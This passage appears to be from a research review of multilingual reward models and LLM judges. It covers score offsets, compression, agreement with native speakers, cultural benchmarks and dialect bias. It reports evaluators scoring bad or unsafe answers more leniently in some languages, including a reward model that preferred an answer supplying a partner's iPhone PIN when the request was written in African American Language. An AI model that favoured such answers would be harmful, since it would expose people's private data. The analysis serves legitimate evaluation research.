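Statisticians call this ratio the reliability of the evidence. When the impression is noisier, the best score to give is closer to the average. Edmund Phelps in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain in 1977, applied this reasoning to employers who find test results less informative for one group of applicants than for another. Such an employer would underrate the group's strongest applicants and overrate its weakest, even without disliking the group.

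With an average of 3 and impressions of 4.5 and 1.5, the scores are:

| Reliability | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.35 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

If the reliability is 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Amharic, the good answer scores 0.6 lower in Amharic than in English, and the bad answer scores 0.6 higher. A study of only the bad answers would find that the evaluator is lenient in Amharic.

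In this model, noise lowers d′. The narrower gap accompanies the lower d′ but doesn't cause it, because multiplying all impressions by w shrinks the gap and the spread equally. If half the answers have a true quality of 4.5 and half 1.5, then V is 2.25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in English, at a reliability of 0.9, and 1.5 in Amharic, at a reliability of 0.5. That makes d′ 6 in English and 2 in Amharic. A developer could stretch the Amharic scores until their averages matched the English ones, but d′ would still be 2.

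The model fits real evaluators only loosely. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss don't minimise squared error, but their training has a similar effect. If the evidence in a certain kind of pair points to the better answer with probability p, the loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). That gap is 3.5 when p is 97% and 0.24 when p is 56%. So training favours narrow gaps where the evidence is weak, but only for kinds of pairs that appear in the training data. It also doesn't determine how high or low the two scores are, because adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged.

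A general chatbot prompted to act as a judge has usually not been trained to give cautious scores. Prometheus was trained as a judge, but its scores jump between 1 and 5, whereas the shrinkage model predicts that an unsure scorer would give many 3s. The derivation also assumes that scores shrink towards the same average in every language. If that average were higher for Hindi than for English, Hindi scores would have an offset as well.

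### Compression, an offset or both

Some of Zhou and colleagues' results look as if scores in other languages are compressed into a narrower range than in English. English scores were lowest on Safety and Chat-Hard, where Greek scores were higher by 1.46 and 1.62 on the paper's standardised scale. On Chat and Reasoning, the sections with higher English scores, Greek scores were higher by only 0.77 and 0.45. A constant offset would have raised all four by the same amount. Scores were also most spread out in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, compared with 4.69 in Persian and 4.70 in Hindi and Turkish.

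Compression probably isn't the whole explanation. The clearest sign is the paper's example of Skywork-LLaMA-8B on Safety. If 23% of bad answers pass a cut-off in English and 67% pass it in Ukrainian, the average bad answer scores about 1.2 standard deviations higher in Ukrainian, assuming normal distributions with equal spread. The model's accuracy on pairs was 93% in English, which implies that good answers scored about 2.1 standard deviations higher than bad ones on average. If good answers had scored the same in both languages, that gap would have shrunk to about 0.9 standard deviations and accuracy in Ukrainian would have been about 74%. It was 87%, which suggests that good answers also scored higher in Ukrainian.

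So the good answers in Ukrainian must have gained points too, probably more than half as many as the bad ones. That implies a real offset and a smaller loss of discriminability. The calculation is rough because each accuracy comes from only 100 pairs. It also covers only the reward model with the largest language effects, so the mix could differ in the other three.

Son and colleagues tested the same reward model, and in their chart it gave good answers lower scores in languages with fewer resources. The difference between the two studies may come from the content, since judging a reply to a loaded question differs from checking whether a reading test makes sense. It may also come from the languages, since the 23 in M-RewardBench all have a moderate or large amount of text online, while most of Belebele's 122 have much less. An evaluator might give inflated scores in a language it handles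 fairly well, but fail to follow the content in one it barely handles. Neither study tested this.

Average scores for the better answers would answer much of the question. Zhou and colleagues must have scored those answers to calculate pairwise accuracy, but their paper doesn't include the averages.

### What happens to good answers

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected about a million scores from four open judges on text in 27 languages. Eighteen are African languages with very little text online, such as Twi, Wolof and Tigrinya. Most of the text was translations, summaries and answers that people had written as examples of good work.

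On average, the judges scored English answers about the same as answers in the most underrepresented languages, so these averages give little sign that judges mark down good answers in those languages. Across nine ways of prompting the judges, the English average minus the average for those languages ranged from −0.13 to +0.21 on a five-point scale. The gaps varied more on single tasks. With the plainest prompt, English scored 0.25 higher on question answering and 0.35 lower on maths, but the maths test had only eight problems per language.

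This is weak evidence against compression, because the test was too easy to show much. Average scores were above 4.5 on question answering and on the translations written by people, which made up about a quarter of the translation data (the rest came from machine translation systems). The sample translation prompt in the paper includes a reference translation alongside the text to be marked. When a person had written that text, the two would have been identical, so a judge could give full marks without understanding either. The summaries in different languages also came from different articles.

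In the same study, Mehrabi and colleagues compared English instructions with instructions in the language of the text. Switching to the translated instructions raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, and Aya's average in Yoruba fell by 2.16. Native speakers had checked the translations in only some of the languages, so poor wording may explain part of this. Zhou and colleagues also translated their judges' instructions, and the differences they found between languages were only about half a point, so some of those differences could come from the instructions instead of the answers. Reward models get no instructions, so this can't explain their results.

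*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) measured how much the reward changed when the answer was translated into ten languages while the prompt stayed in its original language. Consistency varied widely between reward models and between prompt languages. The measure uses the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. A drop may also be appropriate, since someone who asks a question in Korean usually doesn't want a reply in Spanish.

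### Whether uncertainty explains the higher scores

Zhou and colleagues propose that evaluators expect less in languages they know poorly, so an ordinary answer exceeds their expectations. Lower expectations would raise the scores of both good and bad answers, whereas shrinkage towards an average would lower the scores of good ones. The researchers tested whether uncertainty raises the scores of bad answers, which both explanations predict.

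The researchers mainly measured uncertainty by how surprising an answer is, meaning how low a probability it gets from the language model underlying each reward model. A language model assigns a probability to each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researchers added up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer. With results averaged over the four reward models, languages with more surprising answers got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67.

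This measure may reflect little more than length in tokens. For URM, the total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token was almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. The totals differ because the model splits the Hebrew text into about 2.6 times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues defend the total, arguing that an average per token hides the difficulty of a language that the model splits into many tokens. Their argument is reasonable, but the total doesn't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of length.

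The numbers are also oddly large. A model that guessed at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 uses would average about 12 per token. A figure near 34 would mean that the model predicts text far worse than chance, which suggests an error in the calculation.

The researchers also measured uncertainty without using token probabilities. For two LLM judges, they sampled five written verdicts on each answer and measured how much the meanings differed. Languages with more varied verdicts got higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. This is the best evidence for a link between scores and uncertainty. URM gives each answer five separate ratings, and the disagreement among them correlated with the score at 0.73 across languages. Across individual answers the correlation was 0.92, so this disagreement may mostly reflect the score itself.

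Uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the whole shift in scores between languages. In 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and section, an answer's language helped predict its score even after accounting for how surprising the answer was. Within a single language, surprising answers did not reliably score higher. On Chat-Hard, BTRM gave them higher scores in all 23 languages, while URM gave them lower scores in all 23. Zhou and colleagues conclude that part of the shift comes from the language as a whole, not from the difficulty of particular answers.

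### Subtracting the offset

The obvious correction is to subtract each language's average from its scores and add back the overall average. This has the same effect as giving each language its own cut-off. Zhou and colleagues did this for the four reward models. The table shows the difference in acceptance rate, in percentage points, between the most and least accepted languages.

| Section | Before | After |
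|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The average reduction over the 16 combinations was 60.9%. The correction also removed 100% of the variance between the languages' averages, but this would happen with any data, because subtracting each language's average always makes the averages equal. The result therefore doesn't confirm, as the paper claims, that a single constant per language captures the differences.

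Two kinds of difference remain after the correction. One is the spread of scores, which matters most for a strict filter. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off two English standard deviations above the shared average of the bad answers. If scores are normally distributed with the spreads reported for English and Persian, about 2.3% of bad answers would pass in English and 0.6% in Persian.

Some answers also gain or lose more than others when their language changes. After the correction, 81.2% of the variance in scores was common to all versions of the same answer, and 18.8% was specific to the answer and language together. This specific share ranged from 10.8% for BTRM to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma-2-27B. Adding a constant to all scores in a language cannot remove it. It could include translation errors as well as mistakes by the reward models, and it lowers discriminability if it changes which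 answers score highest.

The remaining 11.6-point gap in acceptance may be largely due to chance. With 100 answers per language, an 18.8% share of this kind would produce a gap of about 10 points between the most and least accepted of 23 languages, even if their true acceptance rates were identical. The researchers also seem to have tested the correction on the same answers they used to calculate it, so it might work less well on new ones.

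A more serious problem is that the offsets come from bad answers only. In the example with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the bad answer scored 0.6 higher in Amharic than in English. Subtracting 0.6 from all Amharic scores would return the bad answer to 1.65, but it would also lower the good answer from 3.75 to 3.15, even further below its English score of 4.35. Bad answers would then be accepted equally often in both languages, but more good Amharic answers would be rejected. To avoid this, a developer also needs the scores of good answers.

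### Newer judges

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of their experiment with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which they call frontier judges, although both date from 2025. On Safety, average scores differed between languages by up to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 for Qwen3-32B, and acceptance rates under one cut-off differed by 20 and 33 percentage points, respectively. Both judges scored Hindi and Hebrew among the three most generously treated languages and English among the three most harshly treated.

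*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the older GPT-4o each scored both answers in 1,500 M-RewardBench pairs in each of seven languages. Ranking these judges by the average gap between their scores for the good and bad answers gave quite different orders in different languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. So the gap still depends on the language, and in different ways for different judges.

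The paper doesn't report the gaps themselves, or the average marks, for each language. Its method compares each judge with the others and removes whatever they have in common. If all five judges were half a point more generous in Hindi, or all had a narrower gap there, the results would not show it. Mahmood and colleagues say this and recommend checking against human judgments.

They also compared six judges' marks for software written by AI agents, on a 100-point scale in eight languages. GPT-4o's marks averaged 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points lower in Spanish. Spanish has plenty of text online, so a shortage of text can't explain a swing that large. Relative to the other judges and to its own average, GPT-5.4 marked 8 points higher in Swahili and 7 points lower in English. Both differences are in the direction the older results suggest, but they are within the paper's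 10-point margin of error.

Mahmood and colleagues report that subtracting each judge's own language shift raised the panel's agreement with the M-RewardBench labels from 68.7% to 76.6%. This is surprising, because removing a constant shouldn't make judges better at telling good answers from bad. The corrections for the five judges also add up to zero within each language, so they can't change the panel's average score gap between the two answers in any pair. Ties may explain the increase. The researchers counted ties as disagreement, but tiny rounding errors in the corrected scores would break them at random, and about half would then count as agreement.

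## Agreement with native speakers' judgments

To test how well an evaluator judges answers that chatbots write in languages such as Marathi or Yoruba, researchers ask native speakers to rate those answers and compare their ratings with the evaluator's. The answers may contain grammatical errors and misunderstandings, and translated benchmarks can't show how well the evaluator judges them.

In these comparisons, both the answers and the people marking them change with the language, so an evaluator may agree less with people in one language even if it tells good answers from bad just as well there. Parallel items mostly avoid this problem.

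### Why agreement can differ between languages

One reason is that people's own scores are noisy. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of machine translations into African languages. Two native speakers of each language scored from 0 to 100 how well the translations preserved the meaning. Both speakers scored the same 300 translations, and their scores correlated at 0.74 for Kikuyu, 0.41 for Hausa and 0.25 for Zulu.

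No evaluator can correlate perfectly with scores that contain random errors, but there is a standard correction. If r is the evaluator's correlation with one person's scores and R is the correlation between two people's scores, then

corrected correlation = r / √R

Suppose an evaluator correlates at 0.50 with the true quality of translations in all three languages. Its correlation with one speaker's scores would still differ:

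| Language | R (two speakers) | r (evaluator and one speaker) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Hausa | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Zulu | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Without the correction, the evaluator would seem much worse in Zulu than in Kikuyu. The formula assumes that the speakers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the evaluator's. This assumption fails if, for example, the speakers all favour long answers.

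Correlation with people's judgments also depends on how much the answers in the sample vary in quality. Suppose an evaluator's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the scores correlate with it at 0.71. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.45, although the evaluator is just as good at separating any two given answers. This probably explains some of the low agreement between the Zulu speakers, because the translations into Zulu were generally good. The translations into Kikuyu were much worse. If AI systems produce more uneven work in underrepresented languages, an evaluator's scores could correlate better with people's judgments in those languages than in English, which would hide a loss of discriminability.

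Many studies report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones in both English and Hausa, which gives a d′ of 2.6. If half the Hausa answers are good, kappa is 0.80. If 95% of the English answers are good, kappa is 0.43, although the evaluator agrees with people on 90% of answers in both languages. Kappa also falls when an evaluator is more lenient than people, so a low value could reflect either an offset or a loss of discriminability.

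### How often researchers check their judges

Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed 650 papers on LLM judges and examined how researchers had tested the judges in the 33 that were multilingual or low-resource. In 23, the researchers compared a judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. In two, they checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and in eight they did not test it at all. In three of those eight, they used judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

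Even 23 is a generous count, because one team built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was least needed. The 33 papers included only three sub-Saharan African languages (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba) and no Indigenous American or Pacific Island languages. The survey covers one archive of language-processing research, so better-tested judges may exist elsewhere.

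### GPT-4 and native speakers

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) made one of the first large comparisons in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* Three people marked each of about 7,300 texts in nine languages, then GPT-4 marked the same texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.97 in English, 0.82 in Czech and 0.78 in Japanese. The people's agreement with one another was 0.98, 0.89 and 0.91.

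GPT-4 gave most texts the top score, even when people disagreed about them. This was especially clear in languages with a non-Latin script or less data. But people scored most of the texts highly too, so GPT-4 could have matched many of their scores without telling good texts from bad. An application built on GPT-4 had written the texts, so GPT-4 was scoring its own output.

A smaller experiment tested more directly whether GPT-4 can tell good text from bad. The researchers shuffled 10% of the words in each text and checked whether GPT-4 rated the shuffled version as less natural. For documents written from a short prompt, it never did so in Chinese or Japanese. Hada and colleagues suggest that these languages may have flexible word order, but that explanation doesn't fit Chinese well. The shuffling may instead have barely changed the texts. Neither language puts spaces between words, so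 a program that split text at spaces would have left most of it intact.

A follow-up, *METAL* (2024), addressed the narrow range of quality by having GPT-4 write 1,000 summaries of deliberately varied quality in 10 languages. Native speakers' marks agreed well with one another (kappa above 0.6). With detailed instructions, GPT-4's marks came closest to the human ones overall, but those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo were closer on some criteria in Bengali.

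*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) studied 10 Indian languages, using questions that native speakers wrote separately for each. Half the questions were about health or finance and half were cultural. Three native speakers and GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot answers, with ties allowed, and also scored single answers. The table shows the average kappas.

| Task | Questions | People with one another | People with GPT-4 |
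|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Comparing two answers | Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Marking one answer | Health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Marking one answer | Cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another when comparing two answers, but much less well when marking single answers. Leniency could explain part of this gap. GPT-4 gave higher marks than people did, which lowers kappa for single marks but mostly cancels out in comparisons. However, GPT-4 also missed grammatical errors and made-up facts in the answers, which suggests that it was less able to tell good answers from bad.

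The averages don't show how widely agreement varied between languages. In comparisons, GPT-4 had very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, but in Hindi and Kannada it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. For single marks, its agreement was lowest in Bengali and Odia. On that task, people agreed with one another about equally well in all 10 languages, so noisier human marks don't explain the low agreement in those two languages.

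Ties may explain part of the low agreement in comparisons. When people found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. If chatbots wrote more bad answers in Marathi than in Hindi, this difference would lower kappa in Marathi, even if GPT-4 chose correctly whenever one answer was better.

GPT-4 nonetheless ranked chatbots' overall performance in Marathi much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.82, above the average of 0.76 for the 10 languages. Averaging over many comparisons cancels out many individual mistakes, so a judge can rank chatbots well but still often misjudge single answers, which a reward model has to score. Each language's results are also uncertain because they come from only 20 questions.

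### Consistency is not accuracy

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict in every language, which doesn't require native speakers. They showed five models the correct reference answers to parallel items from five tasks, covering 25 languages in total. The models classified each answer as correct or incorrect, or scored it from 1 to 5. They then calculated kappa, treating each language as a separate rater.

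The reported average kappa is about 0.3, but the values in the main table average less, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores. Verdicts matched the English ones best in European languages such as Spanish and German, and less well in low-resource languages such as Telugu. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was a model trained specifically for multilingual use.

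A judge that rejected the same correct answer in all 25 languages would be consistent but wrong every time. Two of Fu and Liu's results show how much consistency and accuracy can differ. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often a judge gives the same verdict on an item in two languages.

| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
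| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | about 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | about 79% |

GPT-3.5 accepted far more of the correct answers and changed its verdict less often, yet its kappa is much lower. When a judge accepts almost every answer, chance alone would produce nearly all of the agreement, so a few changed verdicts are enough to bring kappa close to zero.

The test also contained no wrong answers, so the results measure only the hit rate (how often right answers were accepted), not the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They do show that the language of an answer can change the verdict.

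### Bashkir and African languages

Studies from 2026 compare judge models with native speakers in languages with much less text. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, had three native speakers mark 100 texts that six language models wrote in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Three small open judge models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, marked the same texts.

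| Criterion | Agreement among speakers (Krippendorff's alpha) | Correlation of judges with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.77 | 0.462 |
| Coherence | 0.69 | 0.334 |
| Language correctness | 0.77 | 0.162 |

The last correlation, 0.162, is not significantly different from zero. Noise in the human marks can't explain why it is so low. The speakers agreed as well on language correctness as on grammar, and averaging three speakers' marks raises the reliability to about 0.91, so correcting for noise would raise the correlation only to 0.17. A narrow range of quality can't explain it either, because the speakers' average marks for language correctness ran from 1.70 for the worst model to 3.82 for the best.

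The judges also used a narrower range of marks than the speakers. Across the three criteria, their average marks for the models ran from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' ran from 1.16 to 3.82. A narrower range alone would not change the order of the models, but the judges rated GPT-2 base above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for language correctness (2.66 to 2.56), while the speakers rated it far below (2.33 to 3.82). This is good evidence that these judges can barely recognise correct Bashkir. It is weaker evidence of a gap between languages, because the researchers did not test the same judges in English, and larger models might do better in Bashkir.

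Mehrabi and colleagues tested their four open judges on about 12,600 translations from Li and colleagues' project. Correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and the prompt. If R is about 0.6, its average for the languages in Li and colleagues' main test set, the correction raises the range to about 0.28 to 0.59.

The same judges also marked English summaries and translations. With the best prompt, their results imply an average correlation of about 0.52 on the English sets, compared with 0.40 on the African set. With three other prompts, the difference was between 0.01 and 0.08. These gaps are small, and the English sets had different tasks and human markers. The African figures also combine all the languages, so they wouldn't show if a judge did well in Hausa and badly in Ewe. It isn't clear which languages they cover, since the paper lists 11 for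 this dataset and five of those, including Swahili and Somali, are not in Li and colleagues' description of it.

### How the prompt changes a judge's marks

The best of these prompts described the judge as a professional translator with experience in the language. The worst, which had the judge translate the text into English first, gave an average correlation with human scores of 0.27. Instructions in the language of the text gave Gemma 3 its highest correlation (0.46) and Aya Expanse its lowest (0.22), so a prompt that works for one judge may not suit another.

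Mehrabi and colleagues also ranked the prompts by the average mark each produced, and checked whether different judges gave similar rankings. On translation, the rank correlation between judges fell from 0.46 in four high-resource languages to 0.04 in the lowest-resource ones. The fall was not steady, since the correlation was 0.02 for Catalan, Persian and Arabic but 0.39 for Hausa and Swahili. On summaries, the correlation was −0.30 even in the high-resource languages.

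These figures are therefore weak evidence that a lack of data makes judges less reliable. They also measure leniency, because a prompt ranks high if it leads to generous marks, whether or not the marks are right.

The marks for the study's mostly human-written texts clustered near the top of the scale. The researchers also had three of the judges mark translations and summaries by AI systems, to find out whether the test was too easy or the judges were insensitive.

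| Judge | Mostly human-written texts, average (spread) | AI systems' texts, average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 (0.68) | 3.68 (1.41) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 (0.61) | 3.35 (1.03) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 (0.72) | 3.32 (1.18) |

The lower averages suggest that the judges detected that the AI systems' texts were worse, so the bunching came at least partly from the test being easy. The wider spread is less informative, because a judge that gave random marks to texts it couldn't interpret would also widen the spread. The paper combines all languages in this check, so the judges could still be insensitive in the least-represented languages.

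### Translation metrics, the longest record

For years, machine translation researchers have trained models to predict human scores and tested them language by language. The best-known family of these models, COMET, works much like a reward model. It takes a source sentence and its translation, usually with a human reference translation, and gives a score. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) compares several such metrics on the same translations. The table shows their correlations with human scores for translations from English.

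| Metric | French | Hausa | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET22 (standard) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| AfriCOMET (built on a model adapted to African languages) | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

All three metrics correlated better with human scores in Hausa than in French. They are unlikely to be better at judging Hausa, so the difference probably comes from the sample or the human scores. Comparing the metrics within one language avoids this problem, because the translations and the noise in the human scores are the same for every metric. COMET22's correlation was almost as high as AfriCOMET's in French but only half as high in Igbo. Scoring every Igbo translation too high or too low by the same amount wouldn't lower the correlation, so this is strong evidence that COMET22 was worse at telling good translations from bad in Igbo.

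Li and colleagues collected a much larger set of human scores and trained a new metric on it. The metric's average correlation with human scores was higher than those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model they tested. It did much better than AfriCOMET in Twi, Luo and Yoruba. These language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

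The annual WMT machine translation competition also tests automated metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models were good at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics that use a human reference translation did better on individual passages. Similarly, GPT-4 ranked chatbots well in Marathi even though it agreed poorly with people on single comparisons. Handling a wide range of languages remained a major challenge for all the methods tested at WMT.

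Metrics can also disagree with one another. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), metrics agreed least on Bhojpuri, Maasai and Marathi. Scores from one metric, xCOMET, correlated with a GPT-4.1 judge's scores at 0.45 in Bengali and −0.01 in Bhojpuri. At least one of the two must have tracked quality poorly in Bhojpuri, unless the translations hardly differed. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers instead used a simple measure of overlap with a human translation.

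One result seems to point the other way. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that four metrics had an average correlation with native speakers' judgments of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. The researchers take this as a sign that metrics may be more reliable in low-resource languages than expected. But if nearly all the Chinese translations were good, the Chinese correlation would be low however well the metrics worked.

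Some evidence of failure is also weaker than it looks. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) leaves BERTScore out of its analysis because the metric gave three systems translating into Fongbe, a language of Benin, nearly equal scores (0.83 to 0.88), while people's scores ranged from 1.03 to 2.20. Nearly equal scores can still rank the systems correctly, although with only three systems, a random ranking would match the human one a sixth of the time.

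## Tests on cultural content and on dialects

An evaluator can read a language well without knowing what makes an answer good in the places where people speak it. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, gives the example of a story that presents jasmine as a pleasant smell in an Indonesian city. The description can be fluent and contain nothing false, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies.

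### Cultural judgments with the language held constant

One way to separate culture from language is to test several cultures in English. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, did this with illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Seven chatbots wrote about 40 stories for each of five African communities. The Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories were in English, and the Xichangana ones, set in Mozambique, were in Portuguese. Nineteen members of these communities scored the stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted local life, and five LLM judges that can read images and text used the same scale.

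The judges' scores correlated with the community's at 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo stories and 0.67 to 0.80 for the Hausa ones. No judge's scores correlated significantly with the community's for the AmaXhosa stories. All three sets were in English, so trouble reading the language can't explain the difference. The difference might come from the test itself, if the four or so AmaXhosa raters disagreed a lot or the stories they rated were all about equally good.

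The judges made a different error on the Xichangana stories, which they scored far higher than community members did, by 35 to 45 points.

*JuICE* covers the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, with answers in English and in each country's main language. Native speakers marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 chatbot answers, and the dataset kept only the errors that every human checker agreed on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge overall, found 55% of these errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged matched errors in the dataset. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36% of the errors, and 55% of its flags matched. The two judges therefore differ partly in how readily they flag a passage.

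The judges may perform somewhat better than measured, because people checked only the errors that other annotators or two older models had noticed. A judge that spots a new error gets no credit for it.

The judges were worse at finding errors of interpretation, such as the jasmine example, than at finding false statements or bad grammar. Interpretive errors made up 46.5% of the errors native speakers found, but only 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found and 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found.

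### A cultural benchmark for reward models

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduces CARB, a benchmark with 8,576 prompts from ten cultures. Its four domains are everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language (mostly idioms). The questions about values come from the World Values Survey, an opinion survey conducted in many countries.

The researchers made each good answer by giving a strong chatbot the prompt and correct notes about the culture, and made the bad answers by giving chatbots notes that did not match. The evaluator must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture, and their agreement was above 80%.

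The table shows the accuracy of the best LLM judge and two classifier reward models.

| Language of the culture | Qwen3-235B (judge) | Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.5% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| German | 83.4% | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| Chinese | 81.4% | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| Thai | 79.8% | 73.6% | 68.6% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 69.9% | 64.3% |
| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.6% | 73.6% |
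| Russian | 78.0% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| Korean | 76.4% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 67.6% | 66.9% |

These percentages look low next to those from pairwise tests because picking one answer from four is harder than picking one from two. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, Qwen3-235B's average of 76.5% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, which would give 89% on a pairwise test.

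INF-ORM beat Qwen3-235B by 6 points in English and lost to it by 14 in Vietnamese. Both evaluators saw the same items, so item difficulty can't explain this reversal. INF-ORM's discriminability (d′) was about 1.8 in English and 1.3 in Vietnamese, and at least part of that drop looks real. All three evaluators did badly in Arabic, however, so the Arabic items may simply be harder.

On average, evaluators did better in languages with more resources. But CARB tests each culture only in its own language, so its results can't show whether INF-ORM's errors in Vietnamese come from poor handling of the language or too little information about Vietnam.

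Evaluators scored highest on safety and lowest on values. Low scores on values are also the hardest to interpret, because the reference label reflects what a country's people tend to say in a survey. An evaluator can miss that label because it lacks information about Vietnamese opinion, or because it picks an answer that many Vietnamese people would also defend.

### Surface cues and a proposed remedy

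The researchers also tested whether evaluators respond to an answer's cultural content or to its wording. They took 100 items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and edited the answers in four ways. One edit changed the cultural fact but kept the culture's name. For example, it might replace "red envelopes" of money with "white envelopes" in an answer about Chinese weddings. The other edits removed the culture's name, rephrased the sentences or changed the answer's language.

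Scores should change most when the fact changes. That happened with three of the ten evaluators, which were also among the best on CARB. The other seven evaluators' scores changed more with the superficial edits. This is evidence that those seven are poor at telling good answers from bad, since their scores depend heavily on features that, apart from the language, don't affect an answer's quality.

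CARB scores also predicted how well a reward model worked for training chatbots. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train a chatbot, then tested the chatbots on cultural tasks. The reward models' accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while their accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%. GPT-4o graded two of the three tasks and had also helped to build CARB, so its biases may have strengthened the correlation. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the third task had fixed answers.

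The paper's remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write criteria suited to the culture before giving a verdict. The training rewards correct verdicts and criteria that make the correct verdict more probable. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. However, an existing method, RM-R1, rose from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it on comparable data. Most of the gain may therefore come from the cultural training data, with the written criteria adding a few points.

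### African American Language

Dialects allow a closer comparison than languages do, because the content and most of the words stay the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English. They used automatic rules to convert the grammar and spelling of 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench, both prompts and answers, into the dialect. They also used 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in the dialect, with human translations into mainstream English.

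| Comparison | Result for the 17 reward models | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on converted pairs | 4 points lower than in mainstream English on average (range 1 to 7) | Discriminability |
| Scores for converted answers | Mainstream version higher in all 17 (effect sizes 0.44 to 1.03) | Offset |
| Scores for human-written texts | Mainstream version higher in 6, dialect version higher in 9, no significant difference in 2 | Offset |

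The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, which lowers d′ from 1.1 to 0.9. BTRM-Qwen-2-7B had one of the largest falls, from 82% to 75% (d′ from 1.3 to 1.0). In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model preferred the refusal, but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

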